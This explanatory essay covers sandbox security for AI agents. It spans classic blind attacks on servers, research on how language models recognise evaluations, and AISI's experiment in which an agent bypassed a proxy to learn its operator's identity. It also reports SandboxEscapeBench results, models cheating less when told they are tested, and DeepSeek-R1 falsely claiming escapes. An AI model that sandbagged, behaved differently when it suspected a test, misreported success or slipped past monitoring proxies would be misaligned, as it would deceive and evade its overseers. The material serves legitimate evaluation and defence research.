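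The remedy dated from 2004, when OpenSSH's *release 3.9* made the widely used remote-login server restart its own program for each new connection, so that every connection got fresh random values. *Fork and exec*, a page on isopenbsdsecu.re, which reviews the security measures of the OpenBSD operating system, traces the idea to a suggestion by Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's founder. OpenBSD's developers extended it to several other services in 2015 and 2016. The same site's *KARL (Kernel Address Randomized Link)* quotes de Raadt's rule against blind attacks, "never reuse an address space".

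An operator who gives each new agent the same unchanged sandbox breaks this rule on a larger scale if what one agent learns can reach the next.

### Noise, and blind attacks without it

According to Keener, the most common criticism of the attack was that it is noisy. It crashes the server hundreds or thousands of times, so the kind of watcher Spengler called for in 2004 would stop it almost immediately. Bittau and colleagues agreed that the attack is noisy but argued that a fast enough attacker could finish before anyone reacted, and one minute gives an administrator little time to notice a log entry. nginx recorded each crash in a file that the server's own account wasn't supposed to alter. But Bittau and colleagues noticed that a successful attacker could still erase the record because the server's processes kept the file open.

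Slowing the server down helps up to a point. With grsecurity's 30-second delay after each crash, the version of the attack that used nginx's source would take about eight hours, and *Hacking Blind* warns that a small site might not notice it overnight. The fully blind version would take up to 20 hours. Hiding the program therefore helps the defender more when there is a delay, because the extra requests a blind attack needs would take up to about 12 hours instead of seconds. OpenSSH 9.8 has a more selective defence that by default penalises the network addresses of clients whose behaviour crashes the server.

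*Speculative Probing: Hacking Blind in the Spectre Era* (2020) points out that the 2014 method doesn't work against the Linux kernel, which can't survive a crash and restart the way a web server does. The attack it introduces, described on VUSec's *BlindSide* page, makes its guesses during speculative execution, where a wrong guess crashes nothing, and reads the answers from side effects in the hardware. Defenses that respond to crashes, such as redrawing secrets after each one, therefore can't stop it. VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, used a single overflow in the kernel to find the kernel's layout and, in another demonstration, to copy out its code. This attack is more relevant than the 2014 one to an AI agent in a container, though it also starts from a flaw, in this case one in the kernel.

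### Whether it is worth hiding the program

Bittau and colleagues concluded that withholding the program, or deliberately altering it, "may not be an effective security countermeasure". Their results support this for servers that restart with the same secret random values. Hiding the program added less than a minute to the attack on nginx. For servers that randomize everything again when they restart, the researchers knew of no general technique that would work even for an attacker with a copy of the program. The new random values were already protecting those servers, so the results don't show whether hiding the program would have helped there.

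Before 2014, Bittau and colleagues knew of no general method for attacking a hidden program on a modern 64-bit system, so an operator could reasonably have relied on keeping a program secret. Publishing a method weakened that protection for every server with the right kind of flaw and restart behaviour, without anyone having to find out what each one was running.

Their conclusion is too strong in one respect, because the attack starts only once the attacker has a flaw to use. Keener found it hard to imagine many situations in which someone would know how to trigger a flaw but have no access to any version of the program. Flaws are much easier to find with the code. The yaSSL flaw could be triggered in three ways, only one of which avoided the canary, and an attacker without the source would have had to find that out by trial and error. Hiding the program also gives more protection when the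 defender allows very few failures. If five crashes shut the service down for good, a blind attacker learns almost nothing, while someone who has the program and a leaked address may need only one try.

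## Tests of what language models know about their own situation

The attackers of 2014 began without a copy of the server's program. A language model in a sandbox hasn't seen the software around it either, but it can use what it learned in training. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developer runs it and what stage of testing or use it is in. Researchers have measured it since 2024, and AI companies now report some results in system cards, the technical documents they publish with new models.

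### What the term covers

TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness* uses a definition from a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The definition includes knowing that one is a model, telling training, evaluation and deployment apart, and knowing one's likely surroundings, such as where the servers are and who has administrative access.

An escape depends mostly on knowledge of the deployment internals, such as the container software, its version and the network around it. Self-knowledge, meaning facts that hold wherever the model runs, such as which company trained it, is of little use against a sandbox. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, mainly affects how the model behaves rather than what it is able to do. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a model might behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it expects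 no real consequences.

### The tests of 2024 and 2025

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories, in *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024). Some questions ask for facts about language models or about what the model can influence. Others test whether the model can predict its own behaviour, recognise text it wrote, or tell whether a short passage comes from a test or from real use. The remaining categories contain instructions that a model can follow only if it knows what it is and doesn't simply imitate a human writer. One type of question asks how many tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) a passage contains.

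All 16 models that Laine and colleagues tested did better than chance. The best, Claude 3 Opus, scored about 50%, while people answering as if they were language models scored about 90%.

That baseline gives some support to the objection that the questions test general knowledge. People can score 90% by knowing how language models work, so a high score need not mean that a model has special access to its own situation. Laine and colleagues found, however, that scores on general-knowledge tests only partly predicted scores on the dataset. Models trained further to act as assistants also scored higher on the dataset than versions without that training, but not higher on general knowledge. The dataset therefore measures more than general knowledge, but the extra part could be facts about itself that a model learned during the assistant training. Almost all of the dataset tests self-knowledge,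 with one category on evaluation awareness. A fixed list of questions could hardly cover deployment internals, because the right answers would differ between operators.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues studied only evaluation awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Li and colleagues report that scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model scored below a simple human baseline overall, which was 0.92.

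The models in this test read finished transcripts and answered a direct question about them. An agent in the middle of a task has less information and isn't asked that question. The test therefore shows that models can recognise an evaluation, but not how often they do so unprompted.

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to testing knowledge of infrastructure, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They gave models practical challenges instead of questions. Five measured stealth (the ability to get around oversight), and eleven measured whether a model could reason about itself, its environment and its deployment to reach a goal. No model they tested reached a level they considered concerning.

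They used the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. They argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that the model in question lacked at least one of them. The weak point is inferring what a model can do in real deployments from how it does on the challenges, because a model can fail an artificial challenge for reasons that wouldn't hold it back in deployment.

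The results also went out of date quickly. In November 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Judging by their names, these challenges concern limits on how much text the model can handle and how often somebody checks its work. The model did about as well on the stealth tests as its predecessor, so the safety case now depended more on the stealth results.

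Even these challenges measure how well a model finds and uses facts about an environment that researchers built for the test. They don't show that the model had any prior knowledge of Google's own systems.

### Evaluation awareness in the models of 2026

Li and colleagues repeated the transcript test with newer models and better controls. They gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The earlier study had asked every model the same five questions, which were chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set could understate a model's score by up to 0.08, so they selected the most effective questions for each model separately.

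Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.87. GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. Among each company's models, the newest did best. All three companies have since released stronger models.

Li and colleagues also found that the models were reacting partly to writing style. Every judge model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would have accounted for none. Researchers who take their real conversations from one company's models and their tests from another's could therefore mistake a difference in style for evaluation awareness.

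A score of 0.89 would also be less useful to the model in practice than it sounds. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is a test, and a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, which is about what 0.89 allows. In 10,000 conversations it would flag 80 tests and 1,980 real conversations, so fewer than 4% of the conversations it flagged would be tests. Flagging only the clearest cases would raise that share, but the model would then miss most of the tests.

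For the newest models, the published figures come mostly from safety audits, where researchers put a model in simulated situations and look for signs that it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

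Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. Anthropic's figure is close to this one, but the two come from different organisations' tests, so they can't be used to judge which model is more aware. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

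Google's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, which covers somewhat older models, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios. The models sometimes recognised a scenario as a test, which usually made them act more safely but occasionally led them to misbehave. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, such levels mark a risk of significant but not severe harm, and a model that reaches one triggers a risk assessment.

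cheema objects that Anthropic's 43% gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. This is a fair complaint, since the same figure could describe a model that behaves a little better under test or one that behaves very differently.

An informal experiment on a related model suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a control task, an ordinary programming problem with exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days and covered few tasks, and peralice describes it as very tentative. It also measures how a model behaves once it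 has been told about its situation, not how well it can work that out for itself.

### Whether stated suspicion means anything

Many reports of evaluation awareness are based on what a model writes in its reasoning before it answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives "This appears to be a test" as a typical sentence. A sceptic can reply that such sentences may be a habit of speech, because models learn to write from text, and a phrase that often comes before a refusal may become part of how a model refuses.

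The sceptic seems to have been largely right in at least one case. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more such remarks than with Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise more to the model refusing more often, and phrasing its refusals differently, than to any large change in how it reasoned about tests. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* describes a comparison of 32,000 responses from six models, in which changes in refusal correlated more reliably with the framing of the prompt than with stated awareness.

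Experiments that edit a model's reasoning have produced different results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that inserting or removing remarks about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that the same kind of edit had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. The two groups studied different models and different behaviour, so both findings may be correct. Remarks about testing may affect whether a model does something forbidden but hardly affect how it answers questions.

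A model's failure to mention testing is also weak evidence of whether it recognises a test. Li and colleagues cite work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned testing less than 1% of the time, but didn't clearly behave as if they were unaware of it. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for signs that they distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones in all six openly available models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered the internal activity associated with test awareness. This changed how readily models complied with harmful requests, though the size and direction of the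 effect varied from model to model. They used "aware" loosely, to describe how a model's responses make it appear.

But models do not always seem to suspect, even silently, that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. Bias fell sharply in almost all models. If the models had already concluded that they were in a test, the note should have had no effect.

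So stated suspicion is a poor measure in both directions. It can also be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Claude Mythos 5 often concluded that real people were simulated and gave invalid reasons.

### Where a model could get such knowledge

Models learn some of this from text, because AI companies, evaluators and academics publish a great deal about how they test models, and much of it ends up in training data. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research and METR, both of which evaluate AI models, in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It had evidently learned who runs such tests and what they look like. A model may also recognise a well-known benchmark because it saw the questions in training.

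Training on tasks with rewards seems to strengthen evaluation awareness even without such text. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) described Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, as often understanding when it was in a test. Anthropic's system card for the model showed stated awareness rising from 20% to 80% during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, described a similar result in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Apollo's researchers had removed every example that showed evaluation awareness from the early phase of a small training run, and the awareness still increased. This suggests that filtering the data won't be enough to prevent evaluation awareness. Filtering out facts about infrastructure is a different problem, since a model can't work out a version number by practising tasks.

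The system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a conversation, is a more direct source. An operator may list the agent's tools, working directory or network access rules there, and the agent then needs no situational awareness to know them. This is also the easiest source to control, because the operator writes it.

Multiple-choice questions and stiff, formal wording also suggest to a model that it is being tested, though *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models rely less on such formatting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that signs of awareness in open models remained after researchers rewrote the prompts to remove differences in format.

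The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, divides the clues that a model is being tested into those in the task and those in the environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared test transcripts with records of the institute's staff using Claude for ordinary programming. An operator can make a test environment more realistic, but the researchers thought clues in the task might be unavoidable, because some risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. A model given such work has good reason to suspect a test, even if the files and network look real.

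### From good scores to knowledge of one deployment

To test directly what a model knows about its deployment internals, researchers would ask it, before it had run any command, which container software, kernel version, cloud provider and monitoring its operator used, and check the answers across many operators. They should compare its score with that of an engineer who knows the industry but has never seen that operator's systems, rather than with random guessing. Much open-source agent software runs in ordinary containers, so a model that answers "a container" will often be right without knowing anything about its own sandbox. None of the tests above includes this comparison.

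Training text also can't directly describe the deployment a model ends up in, because it was written before the model went into use. It can describe an earlier deployment, or a public tool that the operator still uses. A model could learn a secret design in training if the design leaked and the operator kept using it. But the operator may have since replaced the design a model remembers, and the model would have to check its current environment to find out.

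Knowing that it is being tested tells a model little about its environment. Whether an interaction is a test is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit of information in Shannon's sense, and it doesn't reveal details such as the kernel version. It could help indirectly, because many evaluators use Inspect, a public software package from AISI. A model that recognises a test might guess that Inspect is running it and recall the documentation. If the model assigns a probability of one half to the correct package, it still needs one bit of information to identify it.

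An agent that can explore its sandbox may be able to remove that last bit by reading a file, so a low score on any of these tests is weak evidence that an agent can't learn the details of its sandbox.

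## The AISI experiment: what an agent found out from inside a sandbox

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an agent in one of its own sandboxes and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. AISI's paper *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, without breaking out of its container, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out a staff member's full name and reconstructed part of the history of AISI's research.

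### The agent and its restrictions

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a program on the user's machine gathers the user's message, the chat history and a list of permitted tools, and passes them to a language model, and the agent can then write code and run programs. IMDA, Singapore's media and digital regulator, notes that OpenClaw began as a hobby project with limited security controls, and that one database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in it by late April 2026. Those flaws are a good reason to run OpenClaw in a sandbox, but they matter little to this experiment, because they are mostly useful to outsiders attacking the agent, and the experiment looked at what the agent itself could find out.

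AISI blocked the sandbox's access to outside networks, except for the connection OpenClaw needed to its language model. The model ran on other machines, and OpenClaw reached it through internal proxies, which are programs that pass requests along. In *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping*, a summary for the security company NeuralTrust, Pignati (2026) adds that the sandbox was a container on Amazon's cloud. AISI managed it with Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines. The agent could read any file inside the container.

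AISI doesn't say in its post which language model OpenClaw used or how many rounds of prompting it received. Both affect how to interpret the result, because a stronger model would presumably find more, and staff who prompt an agent again after seeing its last answer may steer it towards the next discovery.

### Five discoveries and the clues behind them

The agent found AISI's name in the addresses in its network settings and in TLS certificates. A server presents a TLS certificate when a program opens an encrypted connection to it, so that the program can check that it has reached the right server. The certificate therefore has to contain the server's name, and the names of AISI's servers included "aisi".

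The agent worked out the operator's name from the settings that its container used to look up other machines. Kubernetes divides a group of machines into named areas, and AISI's platform had named this one after the username of the employee running the experiment. Kubernetes puts the area's name into the lookup settings of every container there, so that programs can find their neighbours by short names. Any program in the container can read those settings, and the username was close enough to the employee's real name for the agent to infer it.

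Pignati reports that the agent used details such as hardware identifiers and version strings to identify the cloud provider as Amazon, along with its Kubernetes service, the family of machine and the container software. Programs can read a processor's model so that they can use its features. The kernel version visible inside a container is the host's, and cloud companies often label the kernels they build.

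The agent learned about the internal architecture by reading its own configuration files. To call a language model, OpenClaw needs an address for its requests and a key that shows it may use the service. From these the agent worked out how AISI routed and authenticated its requests. Pignati writes in one place that the agent decoded the keys and in another that it decoded references to them. The difference matters because a reference may not give the access that a working key does. In either case, the keys expired quickly and permitted very little.

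OpenClaw's files contain such details because the program needs them to function. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found that the files also record which model it uses, where it keeps its work, and technical notes on its environment, such as the names of machines it can log in to.

The agent asked the model provider which models were available and received the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. The names were descriptive enough for the agent to work out the order of AISI's research themes from this single request. According to Pignati, the early work involved ciphers and hidden messages, and the later work involved evaluation awareness and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

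None of this required failed attempts, so watching for crashes would not have helped here, though it could have stopped the attacks of 2004 and 2014.

### Why working systems contain these clues

Most of these clues were there because they made the system easier to run. Staff can see whose container is using up the memory if its label includes a username, and a descriptive name lets researchers identify a model without opening its files. Programs find services by name because network addresses change. An operator could replace many of the names with random strings, but staff would then need a list to translate them, stored where the agent couldn't read it.

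Sandboxes also tend to share infrastructure with an organisation's other work. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that supplies sandboxes for training AI agents and relies on the same name lookup, network and management services that its team runs for other purposes. The team had first used a ready-made sandbox service from Amazon, which offered one size of sandbox, no custom software images and, by default, at most 1,000 sessions at a time. One training campaign later needed as many as 1,728 attempts running at once. Building a separate copy of every supporting service for sandboxes would remove many of the names, but it would be a lot of extra work for a team that already runs them.

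Some of the facts weren't secret. AISI had published its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build AI tools for biology, states that it ran on Amazon's Kubernetes service with AISI's Inspect software, and gives the type of graphics processor.

The organisation's name was especially useful because the model already knew from training what AISI does. AISI reports that the agent used this knowledge and the nature of its deployment to conclude that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The prompt may have helped, though. It asked the agent to find out why it had been deployed, which suggested a test because people seldom ask that of an agent they give real work.

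### Three rounds of concealment and restriction

AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round of prompting. It reports that the agent repeatedly found "more inventive approaches to recover the same information". The published details cover three sets of changes.

AISI began by hiding the names and keys. It placed another proxy between the agent and the internal services. The agent saw only dummy keys and addresses, and the proxy replaced them with the real ones in outgoing requests. According to Pignati, AISI also made the lookup settings generic. Using dummy keys was worthwhile whether or not it hid AISI's identity, because the agent had no real key to leak.

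The agent then used software already in the container to bypass the proxy, connect directly to services outside the sandbox, and read AISI's name from their certificates. AISI had changed what the agent could read in its files but had not stopped it from opening its own connections.

AISI responded by limiting the agent to connections within its sandbox, which forced all outside traffic through the proxy. But the proxy still forwarded every kind of request to the model provider, including the one that returned the list of models. AISI then restricted the proxy to requests for generating content.

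These details support a narrower conclusion than AISI's general statement. The organisation's name is the only fact that either account clearly shows the agent losing and then recovering. Neither account describes the agent recovering the operator's name once the lookup settings were generic, or reports any discovery after the last change. The final version may have prevented further discoveries, or AISI may just have stopped there.

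Still, the agent found the hidden name by another route, while neither account mentions a way around the two restrictions on its actions. This is to be expected, because an operator who wants to hide a fact has to find every place where it appears, and missing one is enough for the agent to learn it. If a name appears in 20 places and the operator has a 95% chance of cleaning up each one, the chance of cleaning up all of them is about 36%. An operator can block outside connections without knowing which of them would reveal a name.

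*ReproBAIT* shows that an operator may need to hide very little. Its developers published their platform but kept the test answers in a separate scoring environment that had no network access and that the agent couldn't reach. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a similar approach for agents on Kubernetes. The agent's identity permits it only to call its language model, it can connect only to approved addresses, and it has no access to the Kubernetes control interface. Its tools run in a sandbox with stronger isolation from the host's kernel. An agent could learn this entire design and still have little to attack, although it might well find out who its operator was.

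Restrictions also limit which evaluations AISI can run. AISI points out that many of its evaluations need services it doesn't control, because the agent has to browse the web, read documentation or work with code repositories. An agent that can only request generated text can't do these tasks. For an evaluation that needs the open web, AISI would have to allow some of the traffic it blocked here and decide which requests are safe.

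Another possible defence is to let the agent explore its environment and treat the exploration as a warning. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring for repeated checks of system properties, timing or the behaviour of tools, and limiting what an agent can gain from them. In AISI's sandbox, connections that bypassed the proxy would have been a good signal, since no legitimate task required them. Reading settings and version numbers would have been a poor signal, because a coding agent often has to check which version of something is installed before using it, and people would soon ignore an alarm that went off each time. Marchand and colleagues describe awareness of the available tools and environment as a feature of capable agents.

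### The empty environment

AISI doubts that removing as much detail as possible would stop an agent from recognising a test, because an empty environment can also suggest one. A machine in ordinary use accumulates old files, logs, half-finished work and forgotten changes to settings. A new sandbox has none of these unless its operator adds them.

Security researchers know this problem from malware, which often checks for signs of a sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it finds any. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) found that analysis sandboxes lacked the everyday traces of AI software present on working machines, and that adding convincing ones took much more work than detecting a superficial imitation.

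An empty environment is weaker evidence of a test when many real deployments are also empty. Aonzo and colleagues note that as virtual machines became common, tests became harder to tell from real use. The same could be true of bare containers, because some developers give a coding agent a new one for every task. If one deployment in 100 were a test, and 90% of tests and 10% of real deployments took place in a bare container, an agent in a bare container would have about an 8% chance of being in a test. That is up from 1%, but real use would still be far more likely.

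AISI's name is much stronger evidence of a test, since testing AI systems is central to its work, though its staff also use AI models for ordinary programming. Removing the name can make a test harder to recognise, even if it leaves the environment rather bare. AISI's warning applies more to tasks that imply a long history. For example, if an evaluator asks an agent to sort out a company's accounts on a machine that has never held an invoice, further cleaning won't make the setup more believable.

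Aonzo and colleagues suggest two ways to make tests less dependent on concealment. Evaluators can run the same task in several versions of the environment and report the worst result, which may expose behaviour that changes with the surroundings. They can also use "shadow executions", in which the agent works with realistic services while the operator holds back any action that can't be undone. Both methods allow for an agent that looks for clues, but neither guarantees that it will behave in the test as it would elsewhere, because it may find a clue that all the versions share.

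### Which facts would help an escape

The agent's five discoveries matter for different reasons, and only some of them would help it get out.

| What the agent learned | Use in an escape | Other harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud provider, hardware and software versions | Narrows down which known vulnerabilities might apply | Little |
| Routing and authentication of model requests | Shows which services lie outside the sandbox and how they check requests | Misuse of the service if a key still works |
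| The organisation | Leads to public documentation about its tools | The agent may recognise a test |
| The research history | Almost none | Exposes research themes and what a test may be looking for |
| The operator's name | Only for deceiving a person | Loss of privacy |

The technical facts are the most useful for an escape but reveal little about whether the agent is in a test, because ordinary businesses rent the same machines from Amazon. The organisation's name and research history would hardly help an agent get through a container's defences, but from a list of models made to study sandbagging it could infer that somebody was checking for sandbagging. An operator who cares mainly about preventing escapes should therefore start by hiding the technical facts, while one who cares mainly about honest test results should start with the organisation's name and research history.

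The privacy risk depends on what the agent can reach. An employee's name does little harm while it stays in a sealed container, but AISI is concerned that an agent with access to outside services could include such details in its requests. The agent might do this through its own reasoning or because of a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent reads.

Whether any of this was an escape depends slightly on the definition. The agent never reached the host, and Pignati writes that it exploited no software vulnerability. Under the broader definition, which includes subverting an intended boundary, bypassing the proxy is a borderline case. AISI had built the proxy to conceal its internal services, but the agent directly contacted services outside the sandbox. It reportedly gained only a name from this, and calling that an escape would make the word much less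 useful.

The experiment also shows what an agent could find when asked, not what it would look for while doing something else. An agent fixing a program has little reason to investigate its operator, though it could still come across a name in an error message or a settings file. AISI studied one agent on one platform, and some of the leaks came from local habits, such as naming Kubernetes namespaces after people, where another operator might have used numbers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests* gives some reason to expect similar results with other agents, since companies often base their own on open-source projects such as OpenClaw. The kernel version would probably be visible in any ordinary container, but to use it for an escape, the agent would still have needed a flaw in that version that AISI hadn't fixed.

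## SandboxEscapeBench: escape rates with and without being told the weakness

The OpenClaw agent learned a lot about AISI's sandbox but had no known flaw to use. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, instead put a weakness in every sandbox and told agents to get out. In some runs, they also told the agents what the weakness was. Comparing those runs with the others gives the most direct measurement so far of how much knowing the weakness helps an agent escape.

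### The sandboxes and the tasks

Marchand and colleagues ran each container inside a virtual machine, which acted as the host, so that an agent that broke out of the container would still be isolated from the computer running the test. A file on the virtual machine held a short string, called the flag, and a run counted as an escape only if the agent submitted exactly that string. This rule was necessary because some models falsely claimed success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 70% of its failed runs that the researchers checked.

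SandboxEscapeBench has 18 tasks in three layers. Four concern orchestration software such as Kubernetes, where a typical weakness is an account with too many permissions. Eight concern the runtime, the software that starts each container and sets its limits. Their weaknesses include containers with far too much control over the host, an exposed control interface and known flaws in the runtime itself. The other six concern the kernel, and most of those use known kernel flaws. Marchand and colleagues ran a working solution to every task to confirm it could be solved.

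A security expert rated the difficulty of the tasks from 1 to 5, assuming a professional who knew about container escapes and could look things up. The three tasks at level 1 involve obvious misconfigurations and should take less than ten minutes, and the three at level 2 should take up to half an hour. The seven tasks at level 3 require specific knowledge of a vulnerability or several steps, and should take between half an hour and two hours. The two tasks at level 4 and three at level 5 involve more complicated flaws. Two other experts rated the tasks independently. One agreed with the first expert on only 11 of the 18 tasks and the other on only 10, though the ratings never differed by more than two levels.

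### What every agent knew

Marchand and colleagues told each agent that it was in a container, that the host was a virtual machine running Ubuntu, and where on the host to find the flag. They also told it to look for a weakness in the runtime, the configuration or the kernel, but didn't tell it which weakness was present. In most tasks the agent had full administrative rights inside the container. It could reach the internet but had no search tool.

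Even without a hint, these agents had an advantage over an agent in an ordinary sandbox, because they knew there was a way out. An agent in a well-kept sandbox could search for days without learning whether one exists. Knowing that the search can succeed is a reason to keep going, and the Claude models in the first round of tests never stopped before using up their budget.

### The effect of a hint

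Marchand and colleagues retested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two strongest models in the first round, with a hint that named the type of weakness or the specific published vulnerability.

Without hints, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 performed almost identically. Both solved every task at levels 1 and 2 in every trial, and both succeeded in about 40% of trials at level 3. They solved the same three level 3 tasks, two involving excessive permissions and one a kernel flaw, and failed every trial of the other four. With the hint, Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks doubled and it reached its solutions with far fewer tokens, while GPT-5's success rate changed comparatively little.

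If a hint helps little, finding the weakness wasn't the obstacle, but that can be true whether an agent always escapes or never does. At levels 1 and 2, a hint could not raise either model's success rate because both already found and exploited the weakness every time, so withholding the hint gave no protection. On the four level 3 tasks that GPT-5 never solved, a small effect from the hint suggests that the model couldn't exploit the weakness even when it knew what to look for. The sandbox held on those tasks because the model lacked the skill to escape, and an operator can't rely on later models having the same limitation.

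Finding the weaknesses was a real obstacle for Opus 4.5. In the first results it had no successes at levels 4 and 5, so a doubling on hard tasks must involve level 3. It had already succeeded there in 14 of 15 trials on the three tasks it could solve, so nearly all of the gain must have come from tasks it had never solved unaided. It apparently could exploit those weaknesses once told about them.

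In runs of fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint made both models succeed much sooner. With more tokens, Opus 4.5 kept its advantage from the hint but GPT-5 largely lost it. For GPT-5, the hint mostly saved about 100,000 tokens, or 4% of its budget of 2.5 million. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 understood the environment better by exploring it on its own, and that the hint may have narrowed its search too soon. They may be right, but the results would look much the same if GPT-5 lacked the skill for the remaining tasks.

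### What the hint measures

The environment wasn't hidden from either group of agents. An agent without a hint could still read the kernel version and check the container's permissions, much as the OpenClaw agent had explored its own settings. Agents with a hint also knew which of these facts mattered. The comparison therefore measures how much it helps an agent to know the weakness in advance, for example from an operator's internal list of unfixed flaws.

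An operator has good reason to keep such a list from an agent, since Opus 4.5 would have done better with it. But an operator can deliberately hide only the flaws it knows about, and it can also fix those. Fixing them stops an agent from using them, with or without a hint.

The hint also contains very little information in Shannon's sense. Naming one of 200 equally likely catalogued weaknesses supplies log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and choosing among the benchmark's 18 tasks takes only 4.2 bits. An agent doesn't have to try the possibilities one by one, because one check of the container's permissions can rule out many of them.

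The hint contained few bits but doubled Opus 4.5's success rate, probably because the name of a published vulnerability also helps a model recall what it learned in training about exploiting it. The model already had the knowledge, and the hint identified which part to use. Operators can't remove that knowledge, even if they withhold the hint.

To measure the value of secrecy itself, researchers would have to run agents in containers that differ only in whether the true versions and settings are visible. *SandboxBench*, another test of container security, comes close in that its hard setting leaves the container unchanged and alters only the hints in the prompt. But this too varies what researchers tell the agent, which can still find out the same things by inspecting the container.

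### Computation as a substitute for knowledge

In the first round, Marchand and colleagues gave nine models five trials at each task. Success rates rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. If T is the number of tokens and s the success rate, then approximately

s = a + b log₁₀ T,

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount, b, to the success rate.

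This lets us measure a hint's value in tokens. If a hint raises the success rate by h percentage points, and using ten times as many tokens raises it by b, an agent without the hint could make up the difference by using 10^(h/b) times as many tokens. For example, if b is 20, a hint worth 20 points saves the agent a tenfold increase in tokens. Many runs in the benchmark cost about $1, so making up for the missing hint in one of them would cost about $9 more.

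Unlike an outside attacker, an agent in a sandbox normally runs on its operator's budget, so the operator can limit its tokens, much like limiting password attempts. But useful work also takes many tokens, and a limit low enough to prevent escapes may prevent the agent from finishing its job.

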